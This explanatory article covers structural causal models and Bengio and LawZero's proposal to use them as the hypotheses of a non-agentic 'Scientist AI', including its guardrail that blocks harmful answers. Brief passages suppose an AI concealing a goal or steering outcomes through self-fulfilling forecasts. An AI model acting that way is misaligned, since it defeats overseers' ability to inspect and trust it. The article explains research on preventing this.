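# Structural causal models and latent causes as the hypotheses of a world model

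## What a structural causal model is and what it adds to prediction

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that describes how the variables of a system get their values. Each variable has one equation, which gives its value from its direct causes and a random noise term. An ordinary statistical model describes which values tend to occur together. An SCM does this too, but its equations can also be used to work out what would happen if somebody changed a variable from outside, and what would have happened in a particular past case if something had gone differently. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of representing an outside change by altering an equation to econometrics in the 1940s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed it into a general theory of causal reasoning from the 1990s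 on. The designers of the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions by weighing many theories of the world and would pursue no goals of its own, want each theory to be an SCM.

A correlation that is good enough for prediction may not show what an intervention will do. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) plots toy data in which the activity of two genes, A and B, has the same strong positive correlation with a trait of the organism. Gene A directly causes the trait, so knocking it out reduces the trait, but gene B only shares a cause with the trait, so knocking it out has no effect on it. The activity of either gene can therefore be used to predict the trait, but choosing which gene to knock out requires knowing which one causes it.

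### The parts of the model

In symbols, the equation for a variable X_i is

X_i := f_i(PA_i, N_i)

where PA_i (the "parents") are the direct causes of X_i and N_i is its noise. The sign := marks a direction: the right-hand side produces the left, and one may not rearrange the equation as in school algebra. A single such equation is a causal mechanism. Where the exact function does not matter, the conditional distribution of X_i given its parents can stand in for it.

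A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The usual theory requires that no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, though *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) extends it to systems with feedback. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that most of a causal graph's content is in its missing arrows. A missing arrow from X to Y rules out a direct effect, while an arrow allows one of any size.

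A latent cause is an unobserved variable that helps produce observed ones. If it has arrows into two observed variables, it is a hidden confounder, and it makes them correlate even when neither affects the other. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, so they must give a hidden confounder its own node and equation. Bareinboim and colleagues instead let two equations share an unobserved input, which is equivalent.

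An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for X with X := x and leaves all the other equations and the noise unchanged. This assumes that the mechanisms are separate, so forcing one does not disturb the rest. X has a causal effect on Y if, for some values x and x′, the distribution of Y after do(X=x) differs from the one after do(X=x′).

### Seeing and doing in a worked example

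Let X record whether a person takes a vitamin, Y whether that person stays well through the winter, and U whether the person was in robust health to begin with, which nobody has written down. Half the population is robust, so P(U=1) = 1/2. Robust people take the vitamin more often:

P(X=1 | U=1) = 0.8 and P(X=1 | U=0) = 0.2

Both the vitamin and robust health help a person to stay well:

P(Y=1 | X, U) = 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.4U

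We can write these probabilities as equations using two independent noise terms, N_X and N_Y, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. X is 1 if N_X is below 0.2 + 0.6U, and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 if N_Y is below 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.4U, and 0 otherwise.

Consider first someone who only watches. By Bayes' rule, 80% of the people who take the vitamin are robust, against 20% of those who do not. Hence

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62

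P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18

a gap of 0.44. Now suppose a health service gives the vitamin to everybody, or withholds it from everybody. The equation for X has gone, so X no longer carries any information about U, and half of each group is robust:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30

The effect is 0.20, less than half of the gap that the observer saw. In general form, the two calculations are

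P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) P(y | x, u)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(u) P(y | x, u)

Both lines use the same mechanism for Y, P(y | x, u), and differ only in the mix of people they average it over. The figure 0.62 is right for an insurer who learns that a new customer takes the vitamin, but not for the health service.

If U were recorded, we could compute the interventional line from observational data, because P(u) and P(y | x, u) would be frequencies in that data. Without U, we have only the joint distribution of X and Y: 31% of people take the vitamin and stay well, 19% take it and fall ill, 9% skip it and stay well, and 41% skip it and fall ill.

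Two simpler models reproduce those four numbers exactly. In one, X is a coin toss and causes Y, so that Y=1 has probability 0.62 when X=1 and 0.18 when X=0. In the other, Y comes first, with P(Y=1) = 0.40, and causes X. People who stay well take the vitamin with probability 0.775, and the others with probability about 0.317, perhaps because feeling well makes people keep up their habits. Although both models give the same frequencies, they imply very different effects of an intervention on X.

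| Model | P(Y=1) after do(X=1) | P(Y=1) after do(X=0) | Effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y, nothing hidden | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Y causes X, nothing hidden | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| X causes Y, and a hidden U causes both | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A larger sample of X and Y would only estimate the four frequencies more precisely, and all three models agree on those. Association is symmetric between cause and effect, as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) notes, and some causal model always exists for a given observational distribution, so a good fit alone is not evidence for the direction of an arrow. Other models are also possible, because we don't observe how the people who skipped the vitamin would have fared with it, or how those who took it would have fared without it. If a hidden variable can set those unobserved outcomes without restriction,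 the effect of X on Y can lie anywhere from −0.28 to 0.72.

Hidden causes can even give a correlation the opposite sign from the causal effect. In an example by Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that in this invented disease occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. The drug helps resistant patients, who are a quarter of the population, and harms the others.

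### What would have happened otherwise

An intervention concerns a population, or a person about whom nothing more is known, while a counterfactual concerns a particular case whose outcome is already known. For example, if a woman took the vitamin and stayed well, would she have stayed well without it? Pearl answers such questions in three steps (abduction, action and prediction), and the model above is enough to carry them out.

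Abduction means updating the probabilities of everything unobserved based on what happened. Given X=1 and Y=1, the probability that she is robust rises to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. Her noise term N_Y must also have been below 0.7 if she is robust and below 0.3 if she is not, since otherwise she would have fallen ill.

Action means replacing the equation for X by X := 0, as in any intervention.

Prediction means running the altered model with the revised probabilities. Without the vitamin, a robust person stays well if N_Y is below 0.5, and a non-robust person if it is below 0.1. After abduction, the probabilities of staying well are 5/7 for a robust person and 1/3 for a non-robust person. Weighting these by the revised probabilities that the person is robust (0.90) or non-robust (0.10) gives about a 0.68 probability of staying well without the vitamin.

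That figure is far above the 0.30 for a randomly chosen person without the vitamin, because her history is evidence of both robust health and good luck. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* describes an equivalent construction, the twin model, which adds a second copy of every variable, feeds both copies the same noise, and intervenes on only one copy. Because the noise is shared, the imagined winter describes her rather than a randomly chosen person.

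The answer of 0.68 assumes that the same noise draw applies whether or not she takes the vitamin, which no experiment could check. Suppose instead that each person has two independent noise draws, one that applies if she takes the vitamin and one that applies if she does not. Every probability in the worked example stays the same, with or without interventions. But her good luck with the vitamin is no longer evidence about her luck without it, so the answer falls to about 0.46. Counterfactuals therefore require the equations themselves. A causal Bayesian network, which consists of a causal graph and a conditional distribution for each variable, is enough to work out the result of an intervention but not to answer a counterfactual question like this one.

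Two models of a randomised trial, which Bareinboim and colleagues adapt from Pearl, illustrate the same point in an extreme form. A fair coin determines whether a patient gets the treatment (X), a hidden variable U is a second fair coin, and Y=1 means that the patient lives. In the no-effect model, Y := U. In the reversal model, Y := X xor U, where xor ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. (Their version uses the complement of xor, which gives the same result.) In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients live, so even a trial with a million patients would find no difference between the groups.

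Suppose a patient was treated and died (X=1, Y=0). In the no-effect model, her U must have been 0, so she would have died without the treatment too. In the reversal model, her U must have been 1, so she would have lived without it. The two models agree on every experiment with X and Y, but the probability that she would have survived untreated is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A court deciding who is to blame for her death would need to know which model is right. In the reversal model, the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half, which the trial's average result does not show.

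Counterfactuals also make the doctors' decisions in the dangerous-drug example look better. Among patients who didn't take the drug, only about 2% of those who died would have lived with it, while about 89% of those who survived would have died with it. Giving everyone the drug would be a disaster, but the doctors had largely identified the patients it could help.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

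These examples involve three levels of question: what to expect on seeing X, what would happen on doing X, and what would have happened had X been different. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) orders causal questions this way, with each level requiring more detailed information than the one below. A fully specified SCM determines the answers at all three levels. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that the answers at lower levels almost always leave answers at higher levels undetermined.

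For a given SCM, the level of interventions collapses to the level of observation if every other SCM with the same observational distribution also agrees with it on all interventions. The level of counterfactuals collapses to the level of interventions if every other SCM that agrees with it on all interventions also agrees with it on all counterfactuals. The theorem is that the SCMs for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, which means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution over SCMs has probability 0 of having a collapse. The proof covers acyclic SCMs with finitely many variables, each taking finitely many values.

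"Almost always" hides a difference between the two steps. From observation to intervention there are no exceptions at all. If the observed variables depend on one another in any way, one can build a rival model in which a single hidden variable drives them all and no observed variable affects any other. The rival fits the observations perfectly, and in it every intervention on one variable leaves the others as they were. (If the variables are all independent, one can build in a dependence that observation does not reveal.)

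The step from intervention to counterfactual has exceptions, in which experiments do settle the counterfactuals. For example, let U be a fair coin, X := U and Y := X. An experimenter who sets X finds that Y always copies it, which settles what Y would have been had X been different. In typical models with noise, experiments leave some counterfactuals undetermined. The proof takes two hidden states in which some variable would respond differently and swaps the responses with a small probability, so that the results of all experiments stay the same but some counterfactual changes. The exceptions may not be rare in practice, because a smooth distribution over models gives exact copying zero probability, while engineers try to build exact copying into circuits. This reservation does not apply to the step from observation to intervention.

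*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar result with a different notion of smallness. It shows that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of SCMs. In topology, a meager set is negligible in the way that the fractions are among all the numbers on a line.

Causal inference is still possible despite both results. The theorem applies to data with no added assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues explain in the second half of their chapter which questions can be answered once a researcher assumes a causal graph. In the vitamin example, it would be enough to measure U and assume that nothing else affects both X and Y. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) define the subject partly by its need for assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics.

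### Which graphs the data can tell apart

Causal conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about the graph, so it matters how far data can narrow the choice. Observational data contain a pattern of independences between variables, and three small arrangements within the graph account for the whole pattern.

In a chain, X → Z → Y, X and Y are in general dependent, but they become independent once Z is known, because X affects Y only through Z. In a fork, X ← Z → Y, the common cause Z makes X and Y dependent, and they again become independent given Z. In a collider, X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent but become dependent given Z. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated faults, and either will stop a car from starting. If the car fails to start, finding that the tank is full makes a flat battery much more likely.

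The rule for larger graphs is d-separation. A path between two variables is any route along the edges, whichever way the arrows point. A set S of known variables blocks the path if the path runs through a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S, or through a collider such that neither the collider nor anything it affects, directly or indirectly, is in S. If S blocks every path between X and Y, then S d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given S in every distribution that an SCM with this graph can produce. (The noise terms have to be independent, with any hidden confounder drawn as a node.)

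Two variables can be independent in the data even when an arrow connects them, because influences of equal size can happen to cancel. Change the vitamin example so that U stands for frailty: the frail take the vitamin more often, as before, but are less likely to stay well, with P(Y=1 | X, U) = 0.5 + 0.2X − U/3. The vitamin still raises everyone's chance of staying well by 0.2. But the share of frail people is 60 percentage points higher among those who take it, which lowers their average chance by 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The two influences cancel, so X and Y are exactly independent. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs, so that every independence in the data comes from the causal graph. Most methods for finding causal graphs from data rely on this assumption, and researchers still disagree about how safe it is.

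Even with faithfulness, independences in the data cannot distinguish some graphs. The chain X → Z → Y, the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y all imply that X and Y are independent given Z, and they imply no other independences. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and the set of all such graphs is a Markov equivalence class. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the first variable in each of the two chains is a fair coin, and each later variable copies the one before it with some chance of an error. If that chance is 10% at each step, the two chains produce the same joint distribution of X, Z and Y. But do(X=1) raises the probability that Y=1 to 0.82 in the chain that starts at X, and leaves it at 0.50 in the chain that starts at Y.

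Verma and Pearl found a simple test for equivalence around 1990. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton, meaning the same edges with the arrowheads rubbed out, and the same immoralities, which are colliders whose two causes have no edge between them. Using this test, Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, had a computer count the classes for up to ten variables. Three variables allow 25 graphs, which fall into 11 classes, and one can check this by hand:

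| Edges in the skeleton | Graphs | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One (three possible positions) | 6 | 3 |
| Two (three possible positions) | 12 | 6 |
| Three | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 11 |

Each placement of two edges gives one class containing both chains and the fork, and another containing only the collider. With three edges, no two variables are independent, even conditional on the third, so all six graphs belong to the same class. The collider is therefore the only three-variable graph with any edges whose arrows can all be determined from the independences.

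Even for larger graphs, the classes of tied graphs are small on average. With ten variables there are about 1.1 × 10^18 classes, and Gillispie and Perlman found that a class contains 3.7 graphs on average and that more than a quarter of the classes contain only one. Some classes are much larger, and the one in which every pair of the ten variables has an edge contains 10!, or about 3.6 million, graphs. In general, observational data can at best identify a class, not a single graph (He, Jia and Yu, 2015, *Counting and Exploring Sizes of Markov Equivalence Classes of Directed Acyclic Graphs*).

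All these counts assume that every variable in the graph is observed. Two correlated variables with nothing hidden allow two graphs, X → Y and Y → X. Allowing for one hidden confounder, U, raises the number to five, because U may produce the correlation alone or together with an arrow between X and Y in either direction.

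## The case for causal models as the hypotheses of a Scientist AI

The Scientist AI would keep all the plausible candidates among those five graphs and weigh them, because a system that had to pick one would often pick the wrong one. The idea comes from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *AI Scientists*, an early blog post, Bengio argued that many causal theories fit any dataset, even an infinite one, unless it also contains unlimited experiments on every possible cause. Some of those experiments, such as moving the sun, are impossible. Only one of the theories is correct, and the others may be badly wrong about the effects of an action. Ordinary training can leave a neural network relying on just one of them, so Bengio wants the system to estimate harm by averaging over all the theories that remain plausible.

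Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide the system into two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under it. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so simpler theories start with an advantage. For a question about an action, the average is

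P(y | do(x), data) = Σ_W P(W | data) P(y | do(x), W, data)

where W ranges over causal models. The weights do not depend on x, because acting from outside gives no evidence about which model is true. Suppose that the three vitamin models in the table above were the only candidates and were equally probable. The chance of staying well would then be 0.51 if everyone took the vitamin and 0.29 if nobody did.

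### What causal models would provide

One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The record of similar past actions can mislead, because people's reasons for taking those actions may also have affected the outcomes. In the dangerous-drug example, a guardrail that relied on the survival rate of past patients might wrongly approve giving the drug to everyone.

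Averaging can make a guardrail cautious even when the data do not show which theory is right. If two theories are equally probable, and one predicts a 10% chance of catastrophe while the other predicts none, the average is 5%, enough to block the action at a 1% threshold. But suppose both fit the data equally well and the alarming theory takes 20 more bits to write. Its weight falls to about one in a million and the estimated risk to about one in ten million, so the action goes ahead. The caution Bengio wants therefore depends on the prior as well as the averaging.

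Forecasts raise a different problem, because publishing one can change the outcome. A forecast of an election result may influence how people vote, and a system that could choose between several self-fulfilling forecasts would have some power over the result. In section 3.7.4 of their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose asking how probable an event would be if the system's answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. They call this a counterfactual query, but in the causal hierarchy it is a question about an intervention, because the outcome is not yet known. A causal Bayesian network would therefore be enough to answer it.

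They also warn that the imagined scenario may contradict the training data. It then has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective. An SCM has an advantage here that they do not spell out. If nobody ever deletes the system's answers, conditioning on a deleted answer is undefined, but do(answer deleted) still has a definite result because it replaces an equation instead of selecting past cases. With no such cases in the data, however, the accuracy of that result depends entirely on the model.

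Bengio and colleagues also expect a causal model to be much easier to learn than the answers to every question about the world. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo surpassed human players by training on games against itself, and the rules were enough to generate an unlimited number of these games. In the Scientist AI, the world model would take the place of the rules. Once it had learned the likely mechanisms from real data, it could generate synthetic cases for the inference machine to train on, including rare and dangerous ones, in whatever quantity computing power allowed.

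The Go example supports only half of this argument, because AlphaGo's programmers already knew the rules. A Scientist AI would have to learn its world model, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of system has generally been less successful when it has to learn the model. Small errors in a learned model can also grow when a program searches simulations for good outcomes, because it may find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Bengio and colleagues again propose sampling many models instead of trusting the one that fits best.

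A causal model also divides knowledge into mechanisms that are easy to state one at a time. It is fairly easy to say how likely grass is to be wet if it rains. It is harder to say how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, because the answer depends on sprinklers, melting snow and everything else that wets grass. The world model would contain the easy mechanisms, and the inference machine would approximate the harder calculation. The same mechanism can apply in many situations, so the designers also expect causal models to stay more accurate when conditions change.

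Small mechanisms whose variables are sentences should be easier to read than the weights of a neural network. A user could ask for the reasons behind an answer, and then for the reasons behind those. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from LawZero, the organisation building the system, calls for every prediction to pass through a causal model that people can inspect, which would make it harder to conceal a goal. But the formal design published in 2026 also allows the trained network to answer directly, without listing any causes. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues already expected many of the more precise answers to be hard to interpret. Similarly, a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water still makes quick judgements about it that she may be unable to explain.

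### The formal version, step by step

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into definitions. A statement is a string that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Each statement names a Boolean variable, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "Hello!" is not a statement, but a record of who said it is. Most text enters the dataset in this way, as a communication act, and the truth of what the speaker claimed is a latent variable.

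In Definition 3.6, each causal model W is an SCM over these Boolean variables, in which every variable has finitely many parents and finitely many random noise bits. W is a program that takes a variable's name and returns that variable's equation. It cannot be a list of equations because there are infinitely many statements. W is also a Boolean variable, and W=1 means that all of its equations hold.

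The definition does not allow the system's released predictions to be causes of its own training data. In practice, Bengio and colleagues also require that no parent come later than its child. This rule determines the direction of many arrows. If people take the vitamin in October and we check their health in March, staying well cannot have caused them to take it. But a hidden confounder may come before both, so the vitamin's effect could still be either 0.44 or 0.20.

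The prior, P_0, gives every causal model some probability, and the intended prior gives more to models with short descriptions. The dataset D_n is a fixed list of n statements that someone observed to be true. Conditioning on it gives the posterior:

P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

A neural network called the Predictor, written Q, learns to approximate P_n(y | x), the probability of statement y given statement x. The observations in D_n stay fixed during training, and no training signal depends on what happens after the system gives an answer.

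The estimate Q(y | x) is distinct from the number the system releases, Q̃(y | x), which is a variable in the world and can have effects. Under Requirement 3.28, the Predictor must treat a release as an intervention. Suppose an analyst who has seen a bank's accounts forecasts that the bank will fail. For an outsider, the forecast is evidence that the accounts are bad. If someone sets the forecast regardless of the accounts, it is no longer evidence about them, but it may still frighten depositors. In the same way, adding do(Q̃(y | x) = q) to a query should change the Predictor's probabilities for future events but not for past ones.

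We can then check whether a prediction would still be accurate after its release. If announcing a probability q that the bank will fail makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.5q, then only q = 0.2 is still accurate after the announcement. Other cases may have several consistent answers or none, and the code around the Predictor must choose by explicit rules that people can audit.

The guardrail also uses interventions, comparing the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system gives no prediction. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing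 the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

Under Requirement 3.32, every future variable must have the same mechanism as some past variable. Rain in Montreal in 2030, for example, should follow the same laws as rain in earlier years. Without this requirement, past data would not constrain the mechanisms of future events. The formal wording is weak because an unrelated past variable might happen to have the same function (a binary variable with two binary inputs has only 16 possible functions). Bengio and colleagues explain that they mean analogous events should share a mechanism.

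There may be few good analogies for the effects of the system's own predictions, since people have no history of responding to a Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the system on toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and on synthetic questions that contain do(). This will help only if people respond to the deployed system much as they did in the toy situations.

### What the formalism assumes about learning causes

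Let P* be the true distribution over everything the formalism describes. According to Definition 3.10, a causal model W is correct if conditioning the prior on it gives the true distribution:

P_0(· | W) = P*(·)

Requirement 3.11 is that at least one correct model exists. Bengio and colleagues support it by pointing out that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. The requirement is still strong, because a single program must have the right equation for every statement, whether about rainfall or somebody's intentions. W has no equations for how statements come to be recorded, so the prior must also describe that correctly.

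Definition 3.10 can distinguish between models that agree on all observations but differ under intervention, because its distributions cover the noise variables and the variables that stand for the causal models, as well as the recorded statements. For example, the model in which the vitamin causes health and the model in which health causes vitamin-taking imply the same four frequencies, so if the definition compared only the recorded statements, both would pass or both would fail. But the two models imply different outcomes for a person whose noise terms are N_X = 0.6 and N_Y = 0.3. She skips the vitamin and falls ill if X causes Y, but takes it and stays well if Y causes X. The equations of both models therefore cannot hold for her, and people with similar noise terms make up a nonzero share of the population. Conditioning on a model makes its equations certain, so at most one of the two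 models can be correct.

However, this separation has little to do with interventions. Let N be a fair coin, and compare the model X := N with the model X := 1 − N. The two agree on every observation, intervention and counterfactual involving X, but by the same reasoning at most one of them can be correct. The definition depends on how a model labels its noise, which nobody can observe. A definition based on the effects of actions would have to compare distributions after do(), and Bengio and colleagues note that their formal language does not yet include expressions containing do(). They sketch a way to add them and leave the details for later work.

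Bengio and colleagues also concede that their formalism cannot distinguish some models. In one of their example models, an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds, and in the other the arrow is reversed. Both models allow the same pairs of values, and no experiment could tell them apart because nobody can change one number without changing the other. Both are also wrong about interventions. The first, for example, implies that do(mass in pounds = 10) would leave the mass in kilograms as it was. The two numbers are linked by definition, and Bengio and colleagues expect that they will eventually need a formalism that handles such constraints better. Choosing the wrong arrow here would do little damage, since nobody would try to change one number alone, whereas choosing the wrong vitamin model could lead a health service to the wrong policy.

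Even where only one model is correct, the data may not reveal which one it is. Requirement 3.16 is that the dataset become as informative about the causal models as the observable variables are:

I(D_n; W) → I(O; W) as n grows

Here O is the set of observable variables, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose exactly one of the two vitamin models above holds, each has prior probability 1/2, and we only ever record X and Y. We lack one bit of information about which model holds, and the observable variables provide none of it. Even an empty dataset would meet the requirement, and the odds between the models would stay at one to one however much data we collected.

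A randomised trial would distinguish the two models, because they predict different results and those results are also observable statements. But a statement that nobody could deduce from the data counts as observable only if there is some chance that someone will record it, so experiments that nobody will ever run generally contribute nothing. Requirement 3.16 therefore rules out datasets that permanently miss available evidence, but it does not make the causal model identifiable.

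When several models fit the data equally well, the prior determines how much weight each one gets. This could matter in the vitamin example, where the true model includes a hidden cause and so probably takes more bits to describe than a model with a single arrow. If X and Y were the only data, a prior that favours short descriptions would give more weight to a model that is wrong about the vitamin's effect. Bengio and colleagues expect models with hidden causes to overcome this disadvantage by explaining many different observations at once. Robust health, for instance, would also help to explain sick leave and hospital visits. That is a reasonable hope if people happened to record such things.

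The paper's safety theorem does not guard against this kind of mistake. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but it measures danger by the posterior probability that deployment would cause harm, P_n(harm | do(...)). If the posterior is wrong about a cause, a Predictor that reproduces the error can still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

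### What exists so far

As of July 2026, most of the design was a specification. In their paper, Bengio and colleagues give proofs and informal arguments but no experiments. They list requirements for the step that turns raw text into attributed records, but don't provide a complete algorithm. They require a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior, but don't commit to a particular one. They also assume that the Predictor will learn the intended meaning of statements about unobserved facts, and propose ways to test this, such as checking whether its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

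The world model has the clearest precedent. Researchers have trained neural networks to sample causal models approximately from a posterior, but only for short theories in particular domains, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. Fornasiere and colleagues say the wider project is under way, with each component being tested at increasing scales, but they report no results. They also call it an open problem to ensure that the system accurately evaluates what would happen if it gave a different answer.

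The 2025 plan includes a simpler guardrail for the short term, an existing language model fine-tuned to generate explanatory hypotheses. The full Scientist AI would not start from such a model, because a network trained to imitate people may also learn their goals. Bengio and colleagues still suggest fine-tuning a language model with their objective and data as an experiment, which could give early evidence on whether the approach makes a system safer and its reasoning more accurate.

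## The case that a good enough predictor needs no explicit causal model

An ordinary language model contains no list of causes and effects, and its basic training consists only of predicting the next word. On the rival view, the model will still learn any causal knowledge that improves its predictions, without anyone writing down a graph, so a separate world model made of SCMs would be unnecessary.

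### What records of experiments can teach

People write a great deal about experiments, from reports of medical trials to accounts of fixing a program by changing one line at a time. Suppose a training text describes a survey of people who take the vitamin in the worked example. The best prediction for the share who stayed well is 62%. If the text describes a randomised trial of the vitamin, the best prediction is 50%. A network that predicts 62% in both cases will do badly on trial reports, and training will correct it. In symbols, let R=1 mark the cases in which a coin toss decided who took the vitamin. Then

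P(Y=1 | X=1, R=1) = P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.50

The left-hand side is an ordinary conditional probability, which a predictor can learn. The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, because the equation relies on assumptions from outside the data, namely that the coin flip really did determine assignment and that people in trials resemble everyone else. But the network can benefit from the equation without representing it anywhere.

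Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data remains at the level of association. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data need not be observational. For example, someone who only reads a scientific paper still gets experimental results from it.

Their main experiment tests a more ambitious claim, that a network can learn from records how to do its own experiments. Each episode has a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. An expert program first sets each variable once and observes the effect on the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best action based on the results. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned only to imitate the expert and never acted during training. In every training episode,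 D had no direct or indirect effect on E. In the test episodes, the network chose its own actions, and E depended mainly on D.

The network earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best action than to those of any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network correctly experimented on sets of five that it had never seen the expert test.

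This success depended on variety in the training data. The original training set allowed 1,277 different graphs. When it allowed only 428, the network did less well on new causal links, and with 195 it did poorly. It also did much worse when it could only watch the variables before choosing, even on graphs like those in its training data. People may also benefit from choosing their own tests, since in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) exploration seemed to help adults most when their choice of tests was closely tied to the results they were getting. A Scientist AI would not run experiments itself, so it would have to rely on other people's. The comparison with watching doesn't show how well the network would have done with other people's experiments.

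Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction. In a text game, the player was rewarded for choosing the object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, and had to find out by experiment which of the three properties counted. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the properties counted. Chinchilla could then succeed at a game in which the third counted, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The result was somewhat fragile. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, Chinchilla did far worse on games in which texture was the new property.

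Other studies have had mixed results. Several use a "blicket detector", a machine that responds when certain objects are placed on it. Lampinen and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Kosoy and colleagues in which imitation worked badly on such a task. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes 2025 tests by GX-Chen and colleagues in which language-model agents reliably found the rule when any one of the right objects was enough, but failed when the machine needed a combination. Human adults share this bias. A Bayesian system whose prior covers both kinds of rule would at least keep the combination rule under consideration.

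A network can also predict well with an incomplete picture of what produces the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) probes what a network has learned from how it extrapolates from a small amount of new information. Networks trained on games of Othello tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next. Two positions with different pieces on the board can allow the same next moves, so such a network might predict moves well and still be wrong about what would follow if someone flipped a piece.

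### Predicting the next state from an action

The computer scientist Yann LeCun defends a version of the rival view that does not rely on text. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he argues that pure language models lack the ability to plan and that AI needs a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action:

s_(t+1) = F(s_t, a_t)

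LeCun calls a world model that predicts the results of actions a causal model, although it has no named causes and no graph. A scientist could run virtual experiments by giving it a series of actions and reading the predicted result. A planner could use it to search for actions that lead to a desired state. The state is an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable details, much as the gas law leaves out the positions of individual molecules. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one network to produce the summary and another to predict the next summary.

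For this formula to give the effect of an action, the summary must include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome in the training data. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) illustrates the danger of leaving something out. In its example, an agent walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. A model learns to predict the reward from the agent's past actions, without a record of which bear the agent met.

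Suppose the agent used to hug nine teddies out of ten and one grizzly out of ten. Then 90% of its hugs went to teddies, and the model predicts an average reward for hugging of

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85

An agent that decides in advance to hug whatever it meets will actually average

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

If staying at home earns 0.6, an agent that plans with this model will still go into the forest, where the best strategy averages only 0.5.

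This error can persist however much data the model has, but fixing it does not require recording which bear the agent saw. Suppose the agent always intends to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, but does the opposite one time in ten. If its program records the intention, the model can learn the average reward for a hug that the agent intended (1) and for one that it did not (−0.5). Weighting these by how often the agent has each intention gives 0.25, the correct average reward for hugging. Rezende and colleagues' general method also relies on recording some step between what the agent saw and what it did, which programmers can do because they control the agent. Nobody can do this after the fact for the people whose actions appear in historical records.

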